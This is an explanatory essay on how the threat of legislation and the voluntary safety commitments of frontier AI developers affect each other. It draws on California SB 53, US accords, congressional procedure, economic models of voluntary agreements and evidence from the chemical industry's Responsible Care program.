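# How Legislative Pressure and Voluntary Self-Governance by Frontier AI Developers Affect Each Other

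## What separates a company's safety promise from a law, and who can make either?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Foreign competitors include DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Most of these companies have written safety rules for themselves or signed pledges with governments. Meanwhile, legislators in Washington, Brussels, London and the American state capitals have debated binding rules for them and passed a few. Voluntary rules and legislation affect each other. A company may promise more because its managers fear a law. Legislators may drop a bill because they think the companies have promised enough, or they may copy the promise into the bill.

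"Highest level of capability" is too vague for a court to apply, so a statute needs a more precise definition. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers, and only they face the fines. From 2027, a state department must assess each year whether these definitions still fit the technology and recommend any changes, but only the legislature can make them.

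### From promise to statute

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no statute requires a company to make. Companies often make these promises jointly or to a government. A binding rule is a statute or regulation that a public authority or court can enforce with penalties or orders. There are several forms between an internal company memo and an act of a legislature.

| Form | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
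|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | The company | The company, without telling anyone | The company's own staff | Whatever management decides |
| Published safety framework | The company | The company, in public view | Its staff and any outsiders it invites | Criticism, lost trust, perhaps a claim of deception |
| Joint commitment | Several companies together | The signatories, any of whom can leave | Usually each company for itself | Criticism from rivals and the public |
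| Government-brokered accord | Companies and officials | The signatories; a new government can drop it | Each company, or an auditor it engages | Political displeasure, but no fine |
| Code of practice (EU model) | Independent experts, in a process that a public body runs | The public body, through a new round of drafting | A regulator | Closer scrutiny under the statute behind the code |
| Statute | A legislature | The legislature; a court can strike it down | A regulator, attorney general or court | Fines or court orders |

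A safety framework is a company's own published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it applies when it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are well-known examples. Such a document differs from an internal policy only because it is public, which lets outsiders compare the text with the company's conduct and notice when the company edits it.

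Even a purely voluntary promise can have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, can act against companies that deceive the public, which could in principle include a company whose safety claims don't match its practices. Because of this risk, an analysis in the National Law Review advises companies to check their public safety statements against their internal records. But this protects the public only against false statements, not unsafe conduct. A company that rewrites its framework before it changes its behavior has arguably not deceived anyone.

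Companies also make promises together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets them agree on practices among themselves. More often, a government has taken part. In July 2023 seven companies made the Biden administration the pledges in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which include security testing before release, partly by independent experts. The administration presented these pledges as an early step toward something firmer. In the same document, it announced that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. A year later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) described the resulting order as built on the commitments, which 15 companies had made by the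 end of 2023 and which Apple had now joined.

The accord of September 29, 2026 came from an administration much less inclined to regulate. President Trump signed it with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It covers internal controls, board oversight and outside audits, in which an independent body checks whether a developer's safeguards work as the developer says. The signatories did not create a common government-appointed auditor or agree on one testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so much depends on which auditor each company hires and what it asks that auditor to examine. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’,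 Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* interprets the phrase as political and reputational pressure, since the accord gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model.

An accord can also be private. After a White House meeting with the leading developers in August 2026, officials kept the rules for frontier models private, and smaller AI companies objected, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Outsiders cannot hold anyone to rules they have not read, so in that respect an unpublished arrangement with a government is weaker than a framework that a company posts on its website.

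In the EU, a code of practice accompanies a statute. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the duties in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, apply either way. Signing gives a company a recognized way to show that it meets those duties.

California's statute requires a large frontier developer to write and publish its own safety framework. The developer may revise the framework, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If it fails to follow the framework, only the state's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation. This arrangement is called enforced self-regulation, because the law makes a company write its own rules and then holds the company to them. It is also codification, which means writing into law a practice that companies already follow voluntarily. The California legislature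 recorded in the bill that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but complained that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

So a company can write the text of either a safety promise or a legal requirement. The two differ in whether someone outside the company can force it to keep its word, and in the penalty for breaking it. That penalty may be small. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company subject to California's fines.

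### How officials press companies

Legislative threat is the credible prospect that lawmakers will pass a binding rule if companies do not act. Forestalling is self-regulation that a company adopts to make such a law less likely or weaker. Officials can convey this threat in several ways, which differ in how many people must agree before anything happens.

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, but it binds nobody until both chambers and, normally, the president approve it. Until then, the pressure it puts on companies depends roughly on its chances of passing. Any member can also write a letter. According to the National Law Review analysis, House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. A company can decline such a request without breaking any law, though it may be reluctant to if the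 signatories are about to run the committees.

Committee chairs control hearings and set the agenda. They can also send investigative letters and document requests, and refer matters to government auditors, as the law firm Jones Walker explains in *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026). None of this requires a vote of the full chamber. Because the majority party holds the chairs, one election can give these powers to different people. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) is mainly about supervising federal agencies, but the manual says its lessons generally apply to private companies too. It lists drawing public attention to a problem and gathering information for future laws among the purposes of oversight.

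The manual also uses a distinction from the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures for citizens and interest groups to raise complaints, and respond to them. Few legislators can inspect an AI model, so they will probably rely on fire alarm oversight of frontier developers, through employees who speak up, journalists, and the companies' own incident reports.

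A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Most House committee chairs can issue one alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026). The chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee must notify the ranking minority member (the senior member from the smaller party) beforehand and, where practicable, consult that member 72 hours ahead, but does not need the member's consent. Most Senate chairs need the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote. The chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much technology policy, may also issue a subpoena if the ranking member has not objected within 72 hours, not counting weekends. Its chairman, the Republican Ted Cruz, tried in 2025 to gain the power to issue subpoenas alone, according to Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of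 the 119th Congress* (2025), but the rule in the 2026 survey still lets the ranking member object. If someone refuses to comply with a House committee's subpoena, the committee needs the authority of the whole House to enforce it. Committees adopt new rules in each Congress, so these details can change in January 2027.

Agencies can investigate without asking Congress, within the powers that existing statutes give them. At the FTC, a handful of commissioners make that decision. In July 2026, a 2–0 vote was enough for the agency to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

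The president can act alone through an executive order, a written instruction to the federal government. An order can put a duty on a private company only where the Constitution or an existing statute already gives the president the power. Biden's main order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), invokes the authority of "the Constitution and the laws" and relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on their most powerful models. Orders are also easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's on January 20, 2025, and in June 2026 he signed one under which companies may submit models for government review up to 30 days before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*, but the White House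 dropped that requirement before any legislator could vote on it.

Government purchasing is the least conspicuous way to influence AI companies. Federal agencies can write conditions into their contracts for AI systems, and Jones Walker lists several such rules that the administration issued without new legislation. These rules put the most pressure on companies that want government contracts. Congress can also apply financial pressure, since it decides what agencies may spend.

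Companies also put pressure on legislators. They lobby, and their executives and investors can give to a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

### How a bill becomes law in Washington

A bill becomes federal law when the House of Representatives and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it. Each Congress lasts two years, and the 119th runs from January 2025 to January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by the end of a Congress dies, and its supporters must reintroduce it in the next one. Opponents can therefore defeat a bill by delaying it until the Congress ends.

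A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the House. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes, because a minority can otherwise keep debate open indefinitely, a tactic called the filibuster. The Senate can skip the usual steps by unanimous consent, but a single objection blocks this. On the day of the White House accord, Democrat Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass an AI safety bill, but Cruz objected, Roll Call reported in *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

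The president can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), count 56 Senate seats for the party that won both chambers in November 2026. That is four votes short of ending a filibuster and eleven short of two-thirds of the Senate.

Legislators can get around some of this by attaching provisions to "must-pass" bills, which almost nobody in Congress is willing to let fail. These are the appropriations bills that fund the government and the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy every year. A president who opposes an attached provision cannot veto it without vetoing the whole bill. Lau and colleagues describe members of both parties trying in late 2026 to add limits on AI chip exports to the defense bill. Such a bill could also carry a safety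 duty for frontier developers, or a clause that overrides state safety laws.

Congress can still pass laws in a lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. Departing members can still vote, a party about to lose control has a last chance to use it, and must-pass bills are often still pending. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), thought chip exports might come up in the late 2026 session.

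Because a bill can fail at so many points, the National Law Review analysis predicts that oversight and narrow measures are more likely than a comprehensive federal AI law before the 2028 elections, unless there is a major AI incident. The forecast was written for corporate clients, but it suggests why a frontier developer might worry more about a subpoena or a California law than about a comprehensive federal one.

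### The states, the EU and the UK

American states can pass their own laws without waiting for Congress, and a state bill faces neither the US Senate's filibuster nor a presidential veto. The main federal check on state laws is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Congress can set a floor, which lets states keep stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids them. California's act yields wherever federal law preempts it, and it overrides local ordinances on catastrophic AI risk that cities or counties adopted from 2025 onward.

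There is a dispute over whether anyone but Congress can displace state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast lists an executive order, a White House framework and the FTC's proposed statement as the main attempts to do so in the year to November 2026. None is a statute, and Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the administration has no power to preempt state law in these ways.

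In the European Union, the Commission, its executive body, proposes a law, and the elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers must agree on the text. If the law is a regulation, it applies directly in every member state. In the United Kingdom, a bill must normally pass the House of Commons and the House of Lords and then receive royal assent. A government with a secure majority in the Commons can usually get its bills through, so whether a law passes often depends mainly on whether ministers choose to introduce it.

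## Why would a company limit itself before a law makes it?

A frontier developer spends money and time testing a model for dangerous capabilities, and it could lose a market by promising to hold back a dangerous model. Most of the theory about why companies accept such burdens without a statute comes from economists who studied pollution. In the 1990s and 2000s, governments in many countries made voluntary agreements with polluting industries. *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2001) defines these as arrangements in which firms commit themselves to improving the environment and a regulator encourages or supervises them. Economists call the amount of pollution a firm prevents "abatement". For a frontier developer, the nearest equivalent is the amount of risk it removes through testing, security and restraint. Nobody can measure that risk in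 tons, so these economic models are more useful for understanding an AI company's incentives than for estimating what it will do.

### Bargaining with a law in the background

The simplest model has two players, a regulator and a polluting firm. In Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), the two bargain over how much the firm will cut its pollution. If they fail to agree, a legislature may pass a law, with a fixed probability that neither can change.

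The firm compares the certain cost of an agreement with the cost of the law multiplied by the probability that it passes. If the law would cost the firm 100 and has a 50% chance of passing, the firm should accept any agreement that costs less than 50. If the chance is 10%, it should refuse any agreement that costs more than 10. The regulator also compares a certain improvement with a possibly larger one that may never come. A companion paper by the same two economists, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), shows that when there is only one firm, there is always some agreement that both sides prefer to leaving the outcome to the legislature. A higher probability of legislation generally produces more abatement. If the probability is high enough, the agreement can reach the level that is best for society, though this is not guaranteed.

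Signing a voluntary agreement to avoid a law works only if signing removes the threat of that law. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, treat this as the main difference between a voluntary agreement and self-regulation. In an agreement, the regulator promises to take no further measures, whereas a firm that regulates itself receives no such promise and the policy process continues. American AI accords fall somewhere between the two, because the president can promise not to seek a law but cannot make that promise for Congress or California. A frontier developer therefore has to judge how much its own commitments will reduce the chance of a law.

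### What a smaller chance of a law is worth

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A law would cost a company L = 100. The law passes with probability p0 if the company does nothing and with probability p1 if the company regulates itself at a cost of s. The company expects to lose p0 × L in the first case and s + p1 × L in the second, so self-regulation pays if

s < (p0 − p1) × L.

If a law would cost a company 100 and self-regulation cuts the law's probability from 0.5 to 0.2, the company should spend up to 30 on self-regulation. If self-regulation cuts the probability from 0.1 to 0.04, the same proportional cut, the limit is 6. So companies that face a weak threat of legislation will make only cheap promises, even if those promises reduce the threat by the same proportion.

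In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a firm's voluntary action makes a law less likely because it weakens the regulator's incentive to pursue one. The firm moves first and chooses how much to reduce its pollution. The regulator then tries to negotiate an agreement and, if that fails, asks the legislature for a law. The regulator can improve the law's chances, for example by producing evidence that the pollution does harm or that the law won't ruin the firm, but this work takes resources away from other policies. The more the firm has already done, the less the regulator can gain from a law, and the less work it puts into getting one. Fleckinger and Glachant call this the preemption effect (it is unrelated to the federal preemption of state laws), and it doesn't require the firm to deceive anyone.

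Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, find a similar effect between firms and citizens. In their model, firms first decide how far to restrain themselves, and consumers then decide whether to bear the cost of organizing politically. If they organize, both sides try to influence the law. Suppose a strict law would be worth 25 to a citizens' group and a campaign for it would cost 15. The group would campaign. But if the companies voluntarily provide 12 of the 25, the group can gain only another 13, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so it doesn't campaign. The companies keep their opponents out of politics by making them better off, whereas in standard theories of market entry an established firm keeps a competitor out by making its prospects worse.

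In this model, companies have no reason to limit themselves if citizens would find a campaign too expensive anyway, as Glachant (2004) points out in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*. Anything that makes a campaign cheaper should therefore lead to more self-regulation. A publicized accident or a well-funded advocacy group could lower the cost.

The formula leaves out several things that could matter a great deal. For example, a company that regulates itself early may find a later law cheaper to obey, because it has already hired the staff and built the tests. If early action cuts the cost of the law from 100 to 70, the company in the first example should spend up to 36, not 30. Even if its action leaves the probability at 0.5, it should spend up to 15. Delmas and Terlaak also list the chance to develop new competencies before competitors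 do as a benefit of voluntary agreements.

The formula also assumes that self-regulation makes a law less likely, but it could make one more likely. A company that publishes a working safety framework shows legislators that such frameworks are feasible, and they may then require frameworks by law instead of accepting the voluntary ones as a substitute. California, for instance, made frameworks compulsory after the major developers had adopted them voluntarily. If publishing a framework raises the probability of a law from 0.5 to 0.6, the company loses 10 on top of what it spent.

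### Promises that nobody can enforce

The argument so far assumes that the company keeps its word. Glachant (2007), in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, drops that assumption because regulators have no legal means of enforcing most voluntary agreements. The model in the 2004 working paper has three players: a regulator who wants what is best for society, a polluter, and a Congress that responds to lobbying. The regulator and the polluter first try to agree on a level of abatement. If they cannot, the regulator asks Congress for a law. The polluter then offers campaign contributions that depend on how strict the law is, and a legislator chooses the law by weighing public welfare against those contributions.

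Lobbying makes the law weaker than it should be, but it costs the polluter money. A polluter certain to keep an agreement would therefore accept one somewhat stricter than the law to avoid paying lobbying contributions. In Glachant's worked case, the cost of abatement rises with the square of the amount abated. If the legislator weighs welfare and contributions equally, Glachant's formulas produce a law that requires 50% of the ideal abatement, and the polluter would accept an agreement that requires up to about 71%.

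Now let the polluter break its word. The only punishment is that the regulator goes to Congress after all, and this happens later. People and companies usually care less about a future cost than a present one, and economists express this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 for a patient company. The polluter keeps the agreement only if

cost of the agreement ≤ discount factor × (cost of the law + cost of lobbying).

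With a discount factor of 0.9, the polluter in the example will keep an agreement that requires up to 67% of the ideal abatement, which is still better than the law. With a factor of 0.4, it will keep one that requires only up to about 45%, and the public would be better off with the law. The 2007 article concludes that non-binding agreements can improve on legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the polluter nor the regulator discounts the future heavily. Effective lobbying makes the law so weak that an agreement can easily improve on it, and a patient polluter gives more weight to the later punishment.

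An impatient polluter has a reason to sign any agreement, even one it plans to break, because signing delays the law it would face immediately if it refused, and it minds the same law less if it comes later. Glachant calls this a delaying strategy. Since both honest and dishonest companies are willing to sign, the regulator learns nothing from the signature and has to wait to see whether the company keeps the agreement.

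Glachant's model is probably the most useful of these for thinking about frontier AI. A developer that expects a single year's lead to decide its commercial future may give little weight to later years. It also gains more from delaying a law than the model allows, because Glachant assumes that the regulator can always go back to Congress for the same law. By then the bill may have died with the old Congress, and the new one may have a different majority. But a company that signs many agreements over the years loses more by breaking one, because officials will not believe it the next time.

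### Which threats do companies believe?

A company may respond to a demand that a legislator makes openly, one it infers, or one it only expects. *Legislative threats* (Halfteck, 2008) calls these explicit, implicit and anticipatory threats. Its ten case studies include cybersecurity, executive pay, greenhouse gases and commercial leases.

Passing a bill takes time and favors, so a company may suspect that legislators will give up if it ignores them. In an earlier version of the article, Halfteck (2006) considers what could make a threat to legislate credible anyway: legislators' prior commitments, their reputation, and their emotional motives. A senator who has promised voters a bill would be embarrassed to drop it, and an angry senator may pursue one even when it is a poor use of her time. Even if a threat is sincere, a company also has to judge whether the votes exist, because a determined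 legislator can't pass a bill without allies.

Political scientists call the same pressure the "shadow of hierarchy", where hierarchy means the government's power to settle a matter itself. In the basic sequence, officials make it known that they could legislate, an industry offers rules of its own, and officials either accept the offer or go ahead with a law. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) applied this idea to European environmental policy and concluded that the threat of legislation makes industry willing to regulate itself. Officials have their own reason to accept, since companies know more than they do about technically complex subjects, and this is even more true of frontier AI than of packaging or car exhaust.

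Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best when a strong threat accompanies them. But Meyer describes a case in European intermodal transport, which moves goods by a combination of road, rail and ship, where the Commission's very credible threat to legislate didn't have the desired effect. One general difficulty is that legislators threaten a whole industry, while each company bears the burden of its own restraint.

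### Why companies make promises together

Suppose five equal companies face the same law, which would cost each of them 100. One company can spend 10 on self-regulation, which cuts the probability of the law by 0.06. That is worth only 6 to the company, so it doesn't act. But it is also worth 6 to each of the other four, so the industry would gain 30 from an effort that costs 10. This is the free-rider problem, in which each company would rather let another one pay.

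If all five act, the probability falls by 0.3. Each company gains 30, pays 10 and comes out 20 ahead. This is a good reason for a joint accord, in which each company promises to act because the others do. But the accord is fragile, because a company that quietly stops while the other four continue still gains 24 and pays nothing, which is better than 20. Segerson and Miceli likewise find that free-riding can make an agreement less likely when there are several firms.

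A smaller group may still cooperate. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modeled an industry that must meet a common target for cutting emissions or face a tax. They found that some firms have an incentive to take part even though others free-ride. In the example of the five companies, if only two limit themselves, each gains 12 and pays 10. Neither wants to leave, because the other would then stop too and both would lose their net gain of 2. The remaining three companies each gain 12 without paying anything. With three members, any one of them does better by leaving, as long as the other two keep limiting themselves.

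So an accord that covers every leading developer needs more than the companies' shared interest in avoiding a law. A public ceremony may help because everyone can see who stayed away, and an outside auditor may help by catching a signatory that has stopped making an effort. Differences in size also matter. If the law would cost one company 200 and the others 100, that company will pay the 10 even if no other company does, because it still gains 12.

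The same cost calculation explains why a company might want a law. A developer that already pays for testing competes against rivals that don't, some of them abroad. A law that requires everyone to do the same testing adds little to that developer's costs but raises its rivals' costs. Such a company may sincerely support one bill while trying to prevent a stricter one, so outsiders can't infer much from its general statements for or against regulation.

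### When does the public gain from forestalling?

Suppose a law would remove 80 units of harm, and self-regulation lowers its chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.2. Without self-regulation, the expected reduction in harm is 0.5 × 80 = 40. If the company's own rule removes 40 units whenever the law fails, the expected reduction rises to 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48. If the rule removes only 20 units, the expected reduction falls to 32. Self-regulation therefore leaves the public better off, on average, only if the company's rule removes more than 30 units when the law fails.

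The company cares about the probability of the law, not this calculation, so if a rule that removes 20 units impresses legislators as much as one that removes 40, it will choose whichever is cheaper. Reliability also matters, because a rule that would remove 40 units but that the company follows only half the time removes 20 on average, which puts the public back at 32.

When the threat of a law is weak, the public has less to lose from self-regulation. If self-regulation lowers the chance of a law from 0.1 to 0.04, the expected reduction without it is only 8 units, and a voluntary rule that removes just over 5 is an improvement. People who think Congress will never pass an AI law should therefore welcome even modest promises, while those who think a good law is close should worry about them. Much of the disagreement over voluntary commitments is probably about p0, the chance of a law without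 self-regulation.

There is a good argument that forestalling should not harm the public. Legislators who knew that a voluntary rule removes only 20 units could ignore it and push as hard as before. The chance of a law would stay at 0.5, and the expected reduction would be 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50. If they ease off and end up with 32, they must value the time and effort saved at 18 or more. This fits Fleckinger and Glachant's finding that self-regulation improves welfare when legislation is the regulator's only tool. But their finding assumes a regulator who knows exactly what the firm has done and cares only about the public. Real legislators may overestimate a promise or welcome an excuse to avoid a difficult vote. Overestimation seems a serious risk in AI because developers know far more about their models than legislators do.

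Fleckinger and Glachant reach the opposite result, that self-regulation leaves the public worse off, when the regulator can negotiate an agreement. The firm regulates itself a little in advance, which weakens the regulator's incentive to fight for a law and lets the firm concede less in the negotiation. Frontier developers have both their own frameworks and agreements with governments, so this combination deserves some suspicion. But the result depends heavily on details. If the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not whether it passes, self-regulation makes no difference to welfare. Fleckinger and Glachant also note that self-regulation is beneficial in a 2003 model by Lyon and Maxwell, where any agreement comes after an attempt to legislate and includes a subsidy.

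These models mostly assume that the negotiating official is on the public's side. Hansen (1997) considers a wider range of political settings and warns that voluntary agreements can reduce social welfare and even raise companies' compliance costs. In a later model by Hansen, as Glachant describes it, a politically biased regulator makes a deal with a polluter when Congress would have served the public better. An accord between AI companies and a friendly administration could have the same result.

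Halfteck objects to legislative threats for a different reason. A threat can change what companies do without a majority vote, a presidential signature or court review. A committee chair who could never get 60 votes in the Senate might still get a company to change its policy if the company is unsure about the votes or fears a hearing. Halfteck concedes that threats draw information out of companies and let rules adapt quickly, but he concludes that the damage to democratic institutions outweighs these advantages in the long run. He proposes instead passing statutes that focus on outcomes or risks, take effect only after a delay, and expire under certain conditions. Legislators would then have to vote on the demand, and companies would still have time to adapt.

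### Motives that need no threat

A company may also limit itself for reasons unrelated to a possible law. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, mentions the possibility that pollution is a symptom of inefficient production, so that firms save money by cleaning up. Something similar may hold for AI, since a model that ignores its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one.

Another motive is to win customers, particularly banks, hospitals and government agencies that need to avoid embarrassing failures. They usually can't inspect a model themselves. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* (Cavaliere, 1999) models this problem with one seller and its consumers. The seller offers low environmental quality if they deal only once, but can find it worthwhile to build a reputation for high quality if they deal repeatedly. Repeat business therefore gives companies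 a reason to keep a promise that no court would enforce, but only if customers eventually find out whether they kept it.

Employees and investors can also push a company to limit itself. Fleckinger and Glachant cite earlier research in which workers, managers and shareholders care about social causes and reward companies that support those causes. Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom worry about the technology they are building. Researchers who leave in protest take their expertise with them. An investor may want to avoid owning part of a company that causes a disaster.

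A company can also be liable under existing law if its product injures someone. If a court later asks whether the company took reasonable care, documented tests are useful evidence, even if no legislature ever passes an AI statute. Regulators can offer rewards as well as threats. Innes and Sam (2008) describe an American environmental program, Performance Track, whose participants had to report less often and got more flexible permits. Government contracts could be a similar reward for AI companies.

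Finally, a company's leaders may believe that the technology is dangerous. Such a company would limit itself even if nobody were watching, though perhaps not if it thought that a less careful rival would take its place. Belief in the danger can therefore lead a company to ask for a law that restrains everyone.

These motives can operate together. Fleckinger and Glachant separate them by counting only the abatement a firm does beyond what is profitable for market reasons, so only that extra effort needs a political explanation. Suppose a company would spend 12 units on safety to satisfy customers and staff, and another 20 because of the threat of a law. If the threat disappears, spending should fall from 32 to 12. So if a company keeps some of its safeguards after a bill dies, the bill may still have had an effect.

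### When a law looks certain

If a law will pass whatever the company does, p0 and p1 are both 1, and the company gains nothing by trying to forestall it. The company may still benefit from acting early because compliance will be cheaper. It can also influence what the law requires by developing a practice that legislators then copy.

Suppose a law drafted from scratch would cost the company 100, while a law based on its own framework would cost it 40. If some law is certain to pass, and publishing a detailed framework raises the chance of the cheaper one from 0.2 to 0.6, publishing is worth 0.4 × 60 = 24 to the company. The incentive shrinks as a law becomes less likely, but it remains as long as one might pass. So as a law becomes more probable, a company's aim may shift from avoiding it to shaping it, without any visible change in the company's rules.

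When legislators use a company's practice as a template, the public can benefit if the practice is good and the legislators lack the expertise to design a better one. But this can also write a weak practice into law, or turn one company's habits into a requirement that rivals find expensive to meet. Legislators may also copy a framework that a company wrote for other reasons, so a statute's resemblance to a company's policy shows that the policy was influential but doesn't show that the company intended it to be a template.

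### How to tell the motives apart

Companies rarely admit that they made a promise in order to stop a bill. But different motives should lead to different conduct, and outsiders can observe some of it.

| Main motive | When the company tightens its rules | What it promises | What it does if the threat fades | Its position on binding laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forestalling a law | When a bill gains support but might still fail | Visible measures that answer legislators' complaints | Weakens the rules or stops improving them | Opposes the bill and cites its own rules as a substitute |
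| Delaying a law | Shortly before a vote or decision | Ambitious goals with distant deadlines and few outside checks | Misses the deadlines | Asks for more time |
| Supplying the template | Once a law looks likely, before legislators settle the text | Detailed procedures close to its existing practice | Keeps the practice but loses interest in promoting it | Supports a bill that matches its practice and opposes stricter terms |
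| Customers, staff, investors or liability | When contracts, recruitment, funding or lawsuits require it | Measures that these groups or a court can verify | Keeps the rules | Varies with the effect on its business |
| Belief in the danger | When tests or incidents reveal a new risk | Costly safeguards, including ones that outsiders won't notice | Keeps the rules, unless it fears a less careful rival | Supports rules that bind everyone, even if they cost it more than its rivals |

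The timing of a company's new rules is only weak evidence of why it adopted them. A serious accident makes a law more likely, but it also frightens customers and helps the company's engineers understand the risk, so every explanation in the table predicts tighter rules afterward. A company may also act months before a bill exists because it expects one, so researchers who look only at the weeks after a bill's introduction will miss the effect.

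The most informative cases are those in which a law becomes more or less likely while the danger stays the same. A bill might die because the Congress ended, or a committee might get a new chair after an election fought over food prices. If a company then weakens its rules, it becomes more likely that the company adopted them to forestall a law, unless a competitor released a stronger model in the same month and gave it a commercial reason to weaken them. To tell whether a company wants its own framework copied into law or believes in the danger, researchers can look at what it says about clauses that go beyond its current practice. Wanting its framework copied gives a company no reason to support a clause that would force it to change that framework.

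## Did self-regulation under threat of law work in other industries?

Chemical makers, carmakers, video game publishers and social media platforms have all adopted voluntary rules while they had reason to fear binding ones. The results varied greatly. American shops almost stopped selling violent games to unaccompanied teenagers, while European carmakers missed their emissions target by a wide margin and lawmakers then imposed binding limits. Researchers know most about the chemical industry, because US law requires factories to report their toxic emissions, which lets outsiders compare companies that joined a voluntary program with companies that didn't.

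### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, created a code called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. One of the stated reasons was to avoid government intervention, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). Congress still intervened in 1990, when it amended the Clean Air Act to require plants to meet new technology standards for hazardous air pollutants.

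Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices but no emissions limits. Each company set its own targets, graded its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

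King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of the same size in the same line of business. Members of Responsible Care polluted more than their peers at the start and then improved more slowly. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but the faster improvement after 1990 came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have had more effect on companies outside it, perhaps because activists and the public turned their attention to those companies.

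Comparing members with non-members can mislead because companies chose whether to join. The program will look worse than it was if the companies that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut, and better if they were already planning to clean up. King and Lenox tried to deal with this selection problem by comparing each company with itself before and after it joined or left. The difference between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. But this method uses data only from companies that changed their status during the study, and membership grew only from 130 to 160 companies between 1990 and 1996. The result is therefore good evidence against a large benefit but weak evidence of harm.

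In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used instrumental variables, which meant looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant under study. Suppose local pressure in New Jersey forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care then becomes cheaper for Dow, and its Louisiana plant enters the program for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If Responsible Care works, plants that enter this way should pollute less than comparable plants outside the program. In data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year.

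That figure needs some caution. An earlier draft by the same two economists, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and measured air pollution per employee. In a simple comparison, members' plants looked about 20% worse. Correcting for selection shrank the gap to 3–5%, which was no longer statistically significant, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The method also assumes that what a company such as Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't help it in Louisiana. The safer conclusion seems to be that neither version found that the program reduced pollution on average.

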